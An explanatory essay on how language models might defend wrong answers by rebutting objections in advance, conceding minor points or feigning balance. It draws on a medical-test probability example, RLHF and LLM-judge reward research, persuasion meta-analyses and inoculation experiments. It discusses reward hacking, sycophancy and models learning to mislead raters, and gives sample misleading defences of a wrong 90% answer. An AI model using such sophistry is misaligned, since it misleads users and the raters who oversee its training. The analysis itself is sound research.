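# How language models answer objections in advance when they defend wrong answers

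## What are preemptive rebuttal, weak concession and false balance?

A language model defending an answer can use three moves besides listing reasons in favour. In a preemptive rebuttal, it raises an objection to its own claim and answers it before anyone else raises it. In a weak concession, it admits a minor point against the claim but keeps the claim. In a false balance, it presents two sides in a way that misstates how strongly the evidence supports each. People argued like this long before language models existed, and each move has an honest counterpart.

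These moves matter for language models because training makes the kinds of answer that raters approve of more common. A rater is any person or model whose judgement of an answer helps to score or train a language model. If a wrong answer mentions and dismisses the objection that would show it to be wrong, a rater may take the matter as settled and never use the objection to find the error. Or the mention may raise a doubt that the rater would not otherwise have had. No published experiment appears to have tested directly which effect is larger, so the evidence must come from related settings such as persuasion research and debates between models.

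### A positive test

A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive. How likely is it that this person has the disease?

The tempting answer is 90%. Counting people shows how far off it is. Of 1,000 people, 10 are sick, and 9 of them test positive. The other 990 are healthy, and the test flags about 89 of them. So about 98 people test positive and only 9 of those are sick, which makes the chance about 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

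P(sick | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092

The 90% figure is the share of sick people who test positive. Even trained people confuse it with the share of people testing positive who are sick. David Eddy gave physicians a similar problem and reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 estimated between 70% and 80%, when the right answer was just under 8%. Eddy's study was informal, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, recalls that systematic experiments later found physicians' estimates ranging from 1% to 90%. He says he got the same result from 160 gynaecologists in 2007.

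So a competent rater might well believe this wrong answer. Its decisive objection is short, namely that the disease is rare. A decisive objection is one that would show the answer to be wrong if someone followed it up.

### How approval becomes a reward

A company that builds a language model first trains it on large amounts of text and later adjusts it by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second step. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The top-rated response doesn't have to be right, so if every response to a hard question is wrong, the update still favours the one that scored best.

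A program could score answers to the screening question by comparing the final number with 9%, although the answer "9%, because the test is wrong about 9% of healthy people" would pass by coincidence. But a patient who asks how worried to be wants an explanation and some advice, and no program can check those against an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction. Reinforcement learning works well where an exact checker exists, such as unit tests for code. For proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers, practitioners fall back on learned rewards, which are fragile.

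The older kind of learned reward starts with people. Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. Asking people about every answer that training produces would cost too much, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version it gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula matches the choices that people made:

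P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula accounts for raters' preferences but not for whether an answer is true. If raters tend to prefer an answer of 90% with a good story to an answer of 9% with a dull calculation, a reward model that fits their preferences well will score the 90% answer higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

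The newer kind uses a language model as the rater, called an LLM judge. In Yue and Vance's experiments on short factual questions (*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, 2026), the model in training earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, half a point for "I don't know" and 0 if the judge rejected its answer. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, LLM judges are badly overconfident, react to the order of the options, and can be fooled by a single token (a word or part of one). *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns from practice, though without a measurement, that a less capable judge may accept a very long wrong answer as correct and so mislead the model in training.

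*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, for instance correctness as expert evaluators would judge it with no time limit. The human reward is the rating people give, often in a few minutes. The training reward is an automatic stand-in, usually a reward model. People in a hurry overlook subtle errors and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns the same biases. Training then raises the training reward and may also raise the human reward, but correctness may not improve. Reward hacking means getting a higher score through faults in the scoring rather than by doing the task better.

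Wen and colleagues also reported seeing this in an experiment, but that result is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never saw the story the questions were about, and that the model in training saw so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text it was given. They reran one setting with this problem fixed and some other changes, and found that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how often ordinary training produces the behaviour. The flaw they found also matters more generally, because a rater with nothing to check an answer against can reward only how the argument sounds.

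A related problem appeared in a production system in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The update included several changes, among them a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. User approval rewarded the wrong behaviour in this case, though agreeing with users is a different fault from persuading them to accept a wrong answer.

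The form of a defence deserves attention for two further reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that approving a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because rejection only withholds a reward while approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Yue and Vance found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly repeated it only on that question, but when a grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A model can raise and dismiss an objection on any topic, so if raters reward the habit, it could plausibly spread as length did, though Yue and Vance did not test that.

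### Five ways to defend 90%

The plainest defence is a one-sided message, which gives only arguments for its claim:

> "The test detects 90% of cases, and this person tested positive. The chance of disease is therefore 90%."

A rater who suspects nothing gets no hint of where the error lies. The next version adds a preemptive rebuttal:

> "The chance is 90%. Someone might object that laboratories sometimes mix up samples. But they label and track every sample, so mix-ups are far too rare to matter."

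Rhetoricians call preemptive rebuttal procatalepsis or prolepsis. BYU's online guide to rhetoric defines *procatalepsis* as "refuting anticipated objections". The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920–1922 translation), called it "of extraordinary value in pleading" and especially useful in the opening of a speech. One of his examples comes from Cicero, who had spent years defending people before he prosecuted Verres. Cicero began with the question his audience was actually asking. He said he knew that his new role surprised some of them, and went on to argue that the prosecution was really a defence of Rome's allies.

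The laboratory version addresses a question that hardly matters. Its claims about samples may all be true, but they give the reader no information about whether 90% is right.

Writers on fallacies have names for this sort of choice. The most familiar is the straw man. *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014) describes it by its function, which is to refute an opponent's position, and its form, which is some misrepresentation of that position. A straw man of the rarity objection might be: "Some say the disease is so rare that nobody who tests positive can have it, but clearly some people do." *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added a form that need not distort anyone's words. In this form, as *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarizes it, an arguer misrepresents the overall state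 of a debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticize. It became known as the weak man.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on the varieties of straw man, gives an everyday example of a weak man. A supporter of local food argues that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less and sustains local farms. The critic shows that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about transport, but the other two reasons still stand. The paper also describes the hollow man, in which the arguer invents a silly position and attributes it to nobody in particular, often with the words "some might say". The objection about laboratory mix-ups is a weak man if anyone actually worries about them and a hollow man if nobody does.

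These devices usually target an onlooker rather than the person whose view they misrepresent. A rater reading a model's answer is such an onlooker, and often no opponent is present to object. According to a passage quoted in a discussion under *The weak man*, a blog post on The Non Sequitur, the devices work only if the audience doesn't know the other side's best arguments. Only a rater who knows that rarity matters will see what is missing from the laboratory version. To other raters, the model will seem to have checked for problems and found none.

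In the third version the model does name the decisive objection, and refutes it falsely:

> "The chance is 90%. It is true that only 1% of people have this disease. But that figure describes people before testing. Once the result is positive, the 1% no longer applies, and only the test's accuracy counts."

The objection is the best one available and is worded fairly, so this is not a weak man. The error is entirely in the reply. A positive result raises the 1% to about 9% rather than making it irrelevant. The rater now has all the information needed to find the error, but also has a reason to stop looking for it.

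Suppose that raters approve the one-sided version 40% of the time and the version with the false rebuttal 50% of the time (the figures are invented). If approval earns 1 point and rejection earns 0, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, so training favours the second version, although both are equally wrong. If the mention of rarity instead prompts raters to count the healthy people, approval of the second version might drop to 30%, and training would discourage the false rebuttal.

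A weak concession gives something away and keeps the claim:

> "No test is perfect. This one misses one sick person in ten, so a positive result is not proof. Still, 90% is the best estimate."

The admission is accurate and sounds modest, but it concerns sick people who test negative, and this person tested positive. Even if the test missed nobody, 10 sick people and about 89 healthy ones would test positive, so the chance that this person is sick would be about 10%. The important admission would have been that the test flags far more healthy people than sick ones, but making it would have forced the model to abandon its answer.

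The last version claims to weigh both sides:

> "There are two reasonable views. One starts from the accuracy of the test and gives about 90%. The other stresses how rare the disease is and gives a lower figure. Experts differ, but for someone who already has a positive result the first view fits better."

The question as posed has only one answer, because the three given numbers determine it. To present two balanced views, the model has to make a simple mistake look like a respectable position. *Don't Feed The Trolls* also names this move, calling it the iron man, a reconstruction that makes an argument stronger than it is. The paper considers this appropriate in some cases, such as when a teacher helps a student improve a clumsy point, and fallacious when it brings an argument into the discussion that doesn't deserve to be there.

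### Honest and misleading use

A correct answer can take any of these forms. One with a preemptive rebuttal might read, "The chance is about 9%. That may seem impossible for a test that detects 90% of cases. But healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more positive results than the disease does." One with a concession might read, "The chance is about 9% if the person was picked at random. If a doctor ordered the test because of symptoms, the chance is higher." This concession is substantive because symptoms can change the answer considerably. If 10% of patients with such symptoms have the disease, 90 sick people and 81 healthy ones per 1,000 would test positive, and the chance would be about 53%. A balanced answer that gives both figures can also be correct when the question does not say whether the person had symptoms, since each figure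 applies to a different situation.

So a rater cannot tell from the form alone which answers to distrust. *Don't Feed The Trolls* takes a similar view of the straw man and related devices. A music teacher who says a pupil's playing sounds like a tortured cat distorts the performance in order to help. According to the paper, these devices become fallacious when the arguer uses them to end an argument too early and to portray the other side as not worth hearing.

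The quality of a model's answer depends heavily on which objection it picks, and just as much on whether its reply is sound. The laboratory version and the concession about missed cases both pick the wrong objection. The third version picks the right one, but its reply is unsound. A rater with enough knowledge and time can check both the choice of objection and the reply by reading the answer.

It is harder to tell whether the answer would change if the reply failed. In the correct version, the answer depends on the reply. If half the population had the disease, healthy people would not outnumber the sick, the same calculation would give 91%, and an honest writer would have to say so. The claim of 90% never depended on the laboratory reply, so it would stay the same if that reply failed. To test the falsely refuted version, somebody has to show the model the count of 1,000 people. If the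 model then changes its answer to 9%, it was using the objection to check that answer, but if it keeps 90% and produces a new reply, it was not. Raters who score a single finished answer do not see how the model responds to the count.

A model can do all of this whether or not it means to mislead. The physicians who said 70% or 80% were not lying, and a wrong answer may likewise be the model's own best estimate, insofar as it has one, which it then defends with whatever reasons it can produce. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, a model produced its own solution and then argued for it, without being told to defend an answer it took to be false. The judge models became more inclined to agree with it, whether the solution was right or wrong. When Wen and colleagues distinguish intended from unintended sophistry, they are referring to whether the developers set out to make a misleading model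 or ordinary training produced one.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar distinction between unintended pitfalls and deliberate dark patterns. It classes convincing explanations of wrong answers as pitfalls, because a user may innocently ask a model to explain an answer that happens to be wrong. The study's own prompts, however, told the model to convince the audience that a wrong option was definitely correct and to spend a sentence on why each other option was wrong, which comes close to preemptive rebuttal. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how convincing the wrong answers were at 2.96 before reading GPT-4's explanations and 3.53 after. For Claude and ChatGPT, the ratings rose by 0.06 and 0.10. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ratings given before any explanation differed by as much as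 0.78 between the three sets, even though the questions were the same. The study also didn't test explanations without the sentences dismissing other options, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from them.

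## Are people more persuaded by a message that answers objections?

Ajwani and colleagues could not separate the effect of dismissing rival options from the effect of the other arguments. Persuasion researchers have come closer in experiments that give different groups versions of one message, varying how it treats opposing arguments, and then compare how much each group agrees with the message.

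Suppose a town council wants support for a cycle lane on the high street. A one-sided leaflet would list only the benefits. A refutational two-sided leaflet would add that shopkeepers fear losing trade, then argue that most of their customers arrive on foot. A non-refutational two-sided leaflet would mention the shopkeepers' fear without answering it. The refutational leaflet contains a preemptive rebuttal, while the non-refutational one resembles a weak concession, at least if the lost trade is a minor point.

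### Which version wins, and by how much

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one average, have found that refutational messages are more persuasive than one-sided ones, which are more persuasive than non-refutational ones. Jackson and Allen found this order in 1987, and Allen (1991) found it again in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, tested the order in a new experiment. They used 17 messages because the result from a single message might depend on its topic or wording. The order held, and the effects were consistent across the messages.

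Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999 and summarised it in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (mean r = 0.08), while non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 studies (mean r = −0.05). The meta-analyses probably share many of their experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 1990 experiment did supply new data, although one of its researchers had also worked on the meta-analysis it tested.

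The effect size r is a correlation, in this case between the version people read and how persuaded they were. It would be 0 if the version made no difference, and 1 if knowing the version were enough to predict exactly how persuaded each person was. If the two groups are equally large, each reader either agrees or disagrees, and half of all readers agree, then r converts directly into percentages:

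agreement with the two-sided version = 50% + (r / 2) × 100%

agreement with the one-sided version = 50% − (r / 2) × 100%

With r = 0.08, 54% of those who read the refutational leaflet would support the cycle lane, against 46% of those who read the one-sided leaflet. If opinions in both groups follow a bell curve and we pick one reader at random from each, the reader of the refutational leaflet will be the more persuaded about 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the leaflets were equally persuasive.

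Suppose raters approve a one-sided defence of the wrong answer to the screening problem, 90%, in 40% of cases. An effect of r = 0.08 would raise approval to about 48% for a version with a rebuttal. This calculation only converts the effect size into percentages, and none of these studies shows that the effect carries over to raters judging wrong answers.

### Why the average is a poor guide to a single message

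*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice persuaders face, such as whether to use humour or state the conclusion outright. Together these covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The comparison of one-sided and two-sided messages used O'Keefe's 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, and pooled both kinds of two-sided message. Its mean effect was r = −0.002, the closest to zero of all 30.

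| Compared with a one-sided message | Studies | Mean r | Agreement if half of all readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 42 | 0.08 | 54% against 46% |
| Non-refutational | 65 | −0.05 | 47.5% against 52.5% |
| Both kinds pooled | 107 | −0.002 | 49.9% against 50.1% |

How a message treats objections makes a difference, but the pooled figure is near zero because the two kinds of message have opposite effects that almost cancel out. Weighting each average by its number of studies gives (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107 ≈ 0.001, close to the figure O'Keefe and Hoeken found with a more careful method.

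The effect varies widely around that average. O'Keefe and Hoeken report a 95% confidence interval of −0.035 to 0.030, which is the range in which the true average plausibly lies. It is narrow because there are so many studies. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in one more similar study would plausibly fall, is much wider, from −0.277 to 0.273. In the cycle lane example, the next two-sided leaflet might beat the one-sided one by 64% to 36%, or lose to it by about the same margin.

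A prediction interval is so much wider because it includes real differences between studies as well as uncertainty about their average. In the usual formula, M is the mean effect, SE its standard error, τ the standard deviation of the true effects from one study to another, and t a multiplier close to 2:

prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The two published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.017 and a standard deviation between studies (τ) of about 0.14, which is larger than the average gain from refuting an objection. Some of this variation arises because the 107 studies mix refutational and non-refutational messages, but the gap of 0.13 between the averages for the two kinds accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. If the remaining spread is the same for both kinds and follows a bell curve, a message that refutes objections would persuade less than one that leaves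 them out in roughly one case in four. This is a rough estimate based on published summaries rather than the individual studies.

Researchers try to predict which cases those are by looking for moderators, conditions such as the topic or the audience that change the size or direction of an effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 214 combinations of two moderators, 28 of which concerned one-sided versus two-sided messages. In all but three of the 214, the prediction interval still included both positive and negative effects, so the same is true of at least 25 of the 28. Many of the combinations reuse the same studies, so they aren't 28 separate tests. Still, even a persuader who knows two relevant facts about the situation usually cannot be sure that answering objections will help.

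Other choices in writing a message are not much more dependable. The median of the 30 average effects was about 0.10, slightly above the figure for refutation, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative effects. Giving more evidence was one of the two exceptions, with a mean of 0.225 and an interval from 0.040 to 0.395. All these figures compare two messages, so, as O'Keefe and Hoeken emphasise, r can be near zero even when both messages are highly persuasive.

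The effect varied widely across the 107 studies, but Allen and colleagues found consistent effects across 17 messages. The larger collection is the better guide to how much the effect varies, because messages tested by one team probably resemble each other more than studies by many teams do, and a single experiment can easily miss moderate differences between messages.

The prediction interval matters most to a council printing one leaflet, because that leaflet might backfire. The average also matters in training a language model, because rewards add up over a very large number of answers. A slight average gain could reinforce the habit of rebutting objections even if many individual rebuttals failed. If raters' reactions varied by topic and the model could learn where rebuttals work, it might learn to use them only there. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures don't show which of these would happen,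 but they do show that a small average effect doesn't prove that rebuttals are harmless.

### Being believed and being persuasive

The pattern is less simple in advertising, where buyers know that the advertiser wants to sell and read its praise with that in mind. If an advertisement for a coat admits that the coat comes in only two colours, buyers may take this as a sign that its other claims are honest. Researchers have often found that two-sided advertisements are more credible than one-sided ones, and they commonly cite Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis for this.

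But a more credible message is not always more persuasive. An advertisement that admits a drawback may win the buyer's trust and still make them want the coat less. Which effect is larger seems to depend on how much the buyer distrusted the advertisement to begin with. In three experiments on scepticism towards advertising, two-sided advertisements, which admit drawbacks, made the more sceptical consumers more inclined to buy because they found the advertisements more credible. Less sceptical consumers, who had less distrust to overcome, responded about equally to two-sided and one-sided advertisements.

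O'Keefe and Hoeken left Eisend's meta-analysis out of their set of 30 because its list of effects included several from the same participants, for example when one experiment measured attitudes in two ways. Counting such results separately makes an average look more precise than it is. Eisend's averages were therefore calculated differently from O'Keefe's, which is a reason not to compare them directly, though the credibility effect may still be real.

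A rater told to look for faults in a model's answers may read them as warily as a sceptical buyer reads an advertisement, and even a weak concession could then earn the rater's trust. A rater who already assumes that the model is neutral and competent has little distrust for a concession to remove, so admitting that the screening test misses one sick person in ten might only draw attention to the test's limits. Both possibilities are extrapolations from buyers to raters, and distinguishing between them would require a study that measures raters' trust separately from their verdicts.

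### Why would a refutation persuade?

Allen's meta-analysis tested two competing hypotheses. Allen derived the first from the elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's theory that persuasion works differently depending on how much people think about a message. This hypothesis was that whether a one-sided or two-sided message persuades more depends on whether the audience already favours the message's position. The second, the discounting hypothesis, was that a two-sided message persuades more, plausibly because readers make allowances for a source that looks biased. Allen judged the results inconsistent with the first hypothesis and consistent with the second.

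Trust may help make two-sided messages persuasive, as the discounting hypothesis holds, but something else must explain why refuting the objection matters. A leaflet that mentions the shopkeepers' fear without answering it is at least as candid as one that refutes it. If trust were the whole explanation, both should be more persuasive than a one-sided leaflet. But messages that mention objections without refuting them are less persuasive on average than one-sided messages.

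Readers' own counterarguments are a more likely explanation. A resident who worries about local shops will still worry after reading a one-sided leaflet. The refutational leaflet answers that worry, while the non-refutational one leaves it unanswered and also raises it with residents who had never thought of it. O'Keefe gives much the same explanation for why non-refutational messages do poorly, saying that the advocate "as much as offers reasons to oppose the advocated view". This explanation fits how all three versions ranked, without any appeal to trust.

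A simpler explanation also fits, which is that a refutation is one more argument. The refutational leaflet contains a claim about how customers travel that the one-sided leaflet lacks. This explanation is hard to dismiss because, in O'Keefe and Hoeken's tables, the average effect was 0.225 for more evidence compared with less, 0.19 for strong arguments compared with weak ones, and 0.138 for arguments spelled out compared with arguments left implicit, all larger than the 0.08 for refutation. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to give the one-sided leaflet an extra supporting argument as long and as good as the refutation.

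The average effects don't show which of these explanations is right, but the explanations have different implications for a wrong answer. If answering objections persuades by increasing trust, then even the rebuttal about mixed-up laboratory samples should win approval for the 90% answer, because the model appears to have considered what could go wrong. If it persuades by leaving raters with fewer counterarguments, that rebuttal should achieve little, since hardly any rater was thinking about mix-ups. The false reply to the point about rarity would then be the dangerous one, because it could stop a rater from pursuing the thought that would reveal the error. If it persuades by supplying good arguments, a false reply should help only as long as nobody examines it closely.

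According to O'Keefe's 2002 paper, many experiments have varied how hard people think about a message, often by making its topic more or less relevant to them personally. Strong arguments generally persuade more than weak ones, and their advantage grows when people think harder. A persuader with weak arguments therefore has a reason not to encourage scrutiny. This suggests that a bad rebuttal would help an answer less with attentive raters than with hurried ones, provided that the attentive raters can tell it is bad. But a rater who shares the common confusion about positive tests could study the sentence "Once the result is positive, the 1% no longer applies" for some time and find nothing wrong with it.

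The average effect of 0.08 also doesn't separate sound refutations from unsound ones. It comes from O'Keefe's 42 studies, which compared refuting opposing arguments with ignoring them. O'Keefe notes a similar limit in studies of messages that name their sources. Naming sources helped, but the sources were typically good, so the benefit might not extend to poor ones. Likewise, the 0.08 average might not apply when a model answers an objection falsely.

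### From attitudes to errors

O'Keefe and Hoeken list the usual purposes of persuasive messages, such as getting people to exercise, vote for a candidate, donate to a charity or be screened for a disease. The experiments they reviewed measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. When a message encourages people to attend a screening, there is no mistake for them to find by calculation, and more agreement shows that the message worked. But when a message wrongly claims that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease, readers could find the error by calculation. Researchers then also need to know how the message affected readers' chance of finding the error, which agreement measures imperfectly.

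Research on misinformation is a little more relevant, because it concerns claims that are true or false. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation*, an overview published in *Behavioral Science & Policy* in October 2025, presents such messages as a potential way to correct false beliefs and make people more open to correction. There, a correct message reaches a mistaken reader, whereas a well-defended wrong answer can mislead a rater who started out right. Whatever makes people more open to a true correction might also make them more open to a false one.

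So the evidence about raters comes from studies on other topics, and even a study on the right topic might still not show whether a rebuttal hides the error. Suppose 100 raters read the one-sided defence of 90%, and 40 approve it. Of the 60 who reject it, some have thought of how rare the disease is, while others only find the answer too short. Now suppose that adding the false rebuttal wins over eight of the 60. If all eight had thought of rarity, the rebuttal has hidden the error from people who would otherwise have found it. If all eight had only found the answer too short, the developer has lost no rater who understood the error. Approval rises to 48% either way, so an experiment that records only agreement would report the same effect.

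## Does an answered objection lose its force when it comes up again?

An experimenter could raise the point about rarity again with the eight raters who accepted the false rebuttal, this time giving them the full count of 1,000 people. If they then rejected the 90% answer, the rebuttal would have done little lasting damage. If they dismissed the count as something the answer had already dealt with, the decisive objection would have lost its force. No published experiment appears to have tried this with raters, but psychologists studying inoculation theory have run similar tests on ordinary beliefs since 1961. They give people an objection together with a reply, present the objection later at full strength, and measure how far belief falls.

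### How inoculation is meant to work

The theory comes from the psychologist William McGuire. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compares people who have never heard their beliefs challenged to someone raised in a germ-free environment. Their confidence makes their beliefs look healthy, but they have had no practice defending them. McGuire wrote in a later paper that a weakened objection should stimulate a person's defences without overcoming them, just as the weakened virus in a vaccine stimulates the body's.

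One of the beliefs McGuire used was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Someone who holds this belief first reads that people sometimes attack it, which is mildly threatening because it shows the belief is open to doubt. The person then reads a brief objection, for instance that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities, along with a refutation. Later the person reads the real attack, an essay that develops the objection at length with apparent facts. If the inoculation has worked, the person's belief weakens less than it would have without it.

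McGuire thought this could work in two ways. The reply makes that particular objection less plausible, which helps only if the same objection returns. The threat to their belief also motivates people to look for reasons to support it, which should help against any objection but takes time. The false reply about rarity could protect the 90% answer just by making the rarity objection seem weak. The rebuttal about mixed-up laboratory samples doesn't mention rarity, so it could weaken the rarity objection only by strengthening the reader's belief in general.

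### The experiments of 1961

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis ran the first inoculation experiment on cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear anyone question them. Some students worked through refuted objections to a truism, some worked through arguments in its favour, and some did neither. A few days later they all read a strong attack that used the objections the first group had seen refuted. Belief fell least in that group. The original paper gave too few statistics for an exact effect size, so Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, made a conservative estimate of f = 0.34 against supporting arguments and 0.43 against no message. For two equally large groups,

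f = (difference between the group averages) / (2 × standard deviation)

so the groups differed by roughly 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for research on persuasion.

Some students in the experiment were also asked to write their own defences of the truisms. Foster (1968) reports in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* that about half of those without an outline produced one argument or none. This fits McGuire's idea that people are unpractised in defending such beliefs. Foster was less convinced that they are also unaware of the objections, because students in her pilot study wrote about as many arguments against truisms as against more disputed statements.

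Papageorgis and McGuire then tested whether refuting some objections to a belief also protects it against other objections. It did, though McGuire reports that the protection was weaker than against the refuted objections.

McGuire's next experiment is closer to a rater's situation because everything happened in one two-hour session. He told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They had five minutes for each passage of about 600 words and had to underline its main points. A supportive passage developed two arguments for a truism, and a refutational passage named two objections and refuted them. The attack developed two objections in detail, either the ones the student had seen refuted or two new ones. At the end the students rated their belief on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 when they had read nothing about the truism, and these were the averages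 when an attack came last:

| Read before the attack | Attack repeats the refuted objections | Attack uses new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The attack alone lowered belief by 2.50 points. The share of this loss that a defence prevented is

protection = (belief after defence and attack − belief after attack alone) / (belief without attack − belief after attack alone)

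By this measure, refuted objections that came back lost about 89% of their force, or (12.16 − 9.94) / (12.44 − 9.94), while new objections, which nobody had answered, lost about 1%. The refuted objections lost this much within a single session, even though they returned in a much stronger form.

Reading only supporting arguments or only refuted objections didn't reliably protect students' belief against new objections, but reading both prevented about half the loss (last row of the table). McGuire's explanation was that refuted objections show people that their belief needs support, which the supporting arguments then supply. A model's defence of a wrong answer nearly always includes supporting arguments. For example, it might cite the 90% detection rate as well as dismissing laboratory mix-ups. If McGuire's result carried over, such an answer could weaken the effect of the objection about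 rarity without mentioning it. However, students who got both passages read twice as much material defending the belief, so the experiment leaves it unclear whether the combination helped or just the amount of material.

Each student took part in several conditions, each with a different truism. In half of the conditions that combined a defence with an attack, the attack came first. McGuire had expected a defence to work better in that order, but it made almost no difference. Belief ended at 12.31 when the refutation followed the attack and at 12.16 when it came before. This is relevant to raters who think of the disease's rarity when they read the question, before they reach the model's reply, because a refutation in McGuire's experiment was about as effective against an objection that people had already taken in.

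McGuire also measured belief in groups that read a defence but no attack. Supporting arguments raised belief the most, to 13.48, and refuted objections didn't raise it at all. Yet refuted objections protected belief far better than supporting arguments did when the same objections came up again. He concluded that the immediate effect of a defence poorly predicts the resistance it produces. If that is true of model answers, the small average gain from refutation in the studies of immediate agreement (r = 0.08) could understate how much a rebuttal weakens an objection that comes up later.

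### How well the result has held up

Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities. They used one of the original truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a new one, about the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the first message. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had received no first message. The effect size for inoculation was f = 0.26 compared with supporting arguments and f = 0.21 compared with no message.

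Belief fell about one point less in the inoculated group than in the group given supporting arguments, but about half of that advantage comes from where the students started. After the first message, belief on a 15-point scale was 12.91 in the inoculated group and 13.38 in the supportive group, because the messages had already influenced it. After the attack, it was 11.51 and 10.97. Inoculated students therefore ended up about half a point higher, a real but modest benefit. On antibiotics alone, their belief did not fall reliably less than that of students who had read nothing. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the sixty-year-old texts may have lost credibility. They also excluded 188 students whose belief was below 10 after the first message, so the results describe only people who still held the belief before the attack.

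The usual source for an average effect is a meta-analysis of 54 cases by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010), which includes none of McGuire's own studies because they reported too few statistics. According to Fransen and colleagues, the average effects of inoculation were about f = 0.21 compared with no message and f = 0.11 compared with supporting arguments. If we pick one person at random from each group, the inoculated person will hold the more favourable belief after the attack about 62 times in 100 in the first comparison and 56 times in 100 in the second. Effects this small have almost the same value as f and as r, so the advantage of refuted objections over supporting arguments was about 0.11 after an attack, not much larger than the 0.08 for immediate agreement. McGuire's 89% is probably the high end of what refutation can do.

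Banas and Rains also found that refuting different objections from those in the attack worked as well as refuting the same ones, which contradicts McGuire's single-session result. McGuire attributed such differences to timing. He thought people need time to build up reasons for a belief, and the two earlier studies that found protection against new objections had left gaps of two days and one week. But Banas and Rains found about equal resistance whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, which counts against his explanation. They also found no reliable increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, although threat is central to McGuire's theory.

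The choice of topics might explain the difference better. Many later studies used contested topics rather than truisms, and McGuire warned that his results might not apply to beliefs people know to be controversial. Someone who already has reasons for a contested belief is much like McGuire's students who read both kinds of passage, and those students did resist new objections. This is a conjecture, because comparing different studies cannot isolate the effect of topic.

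Two other experiments suggest that the protection is broad. Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009), in *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, found that a second attack weakened the protection somewhat, and that repeating the first attack's content made no difference. Inoculated people still kept their attitudes better than people who had read supporting arguments or nothing. *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) reports that protection extended to subjects the message had not covered, for two of the three subjects tested, apparently because inoculated people argued back more against the attacks. A rater who learned to argue back might also resist a critic's sound objections, since the habit does not depend on the objection being bad.

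### Better judgement or more distrust?

More recent research uses inoculation against misinformation, and often teaches people to recognise manipulation in general rather than refuting a particular claim. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players produce fake news to learn the tricks. Researchers then test whether players have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, because a player who distrusts everything will also reject more false headlines.

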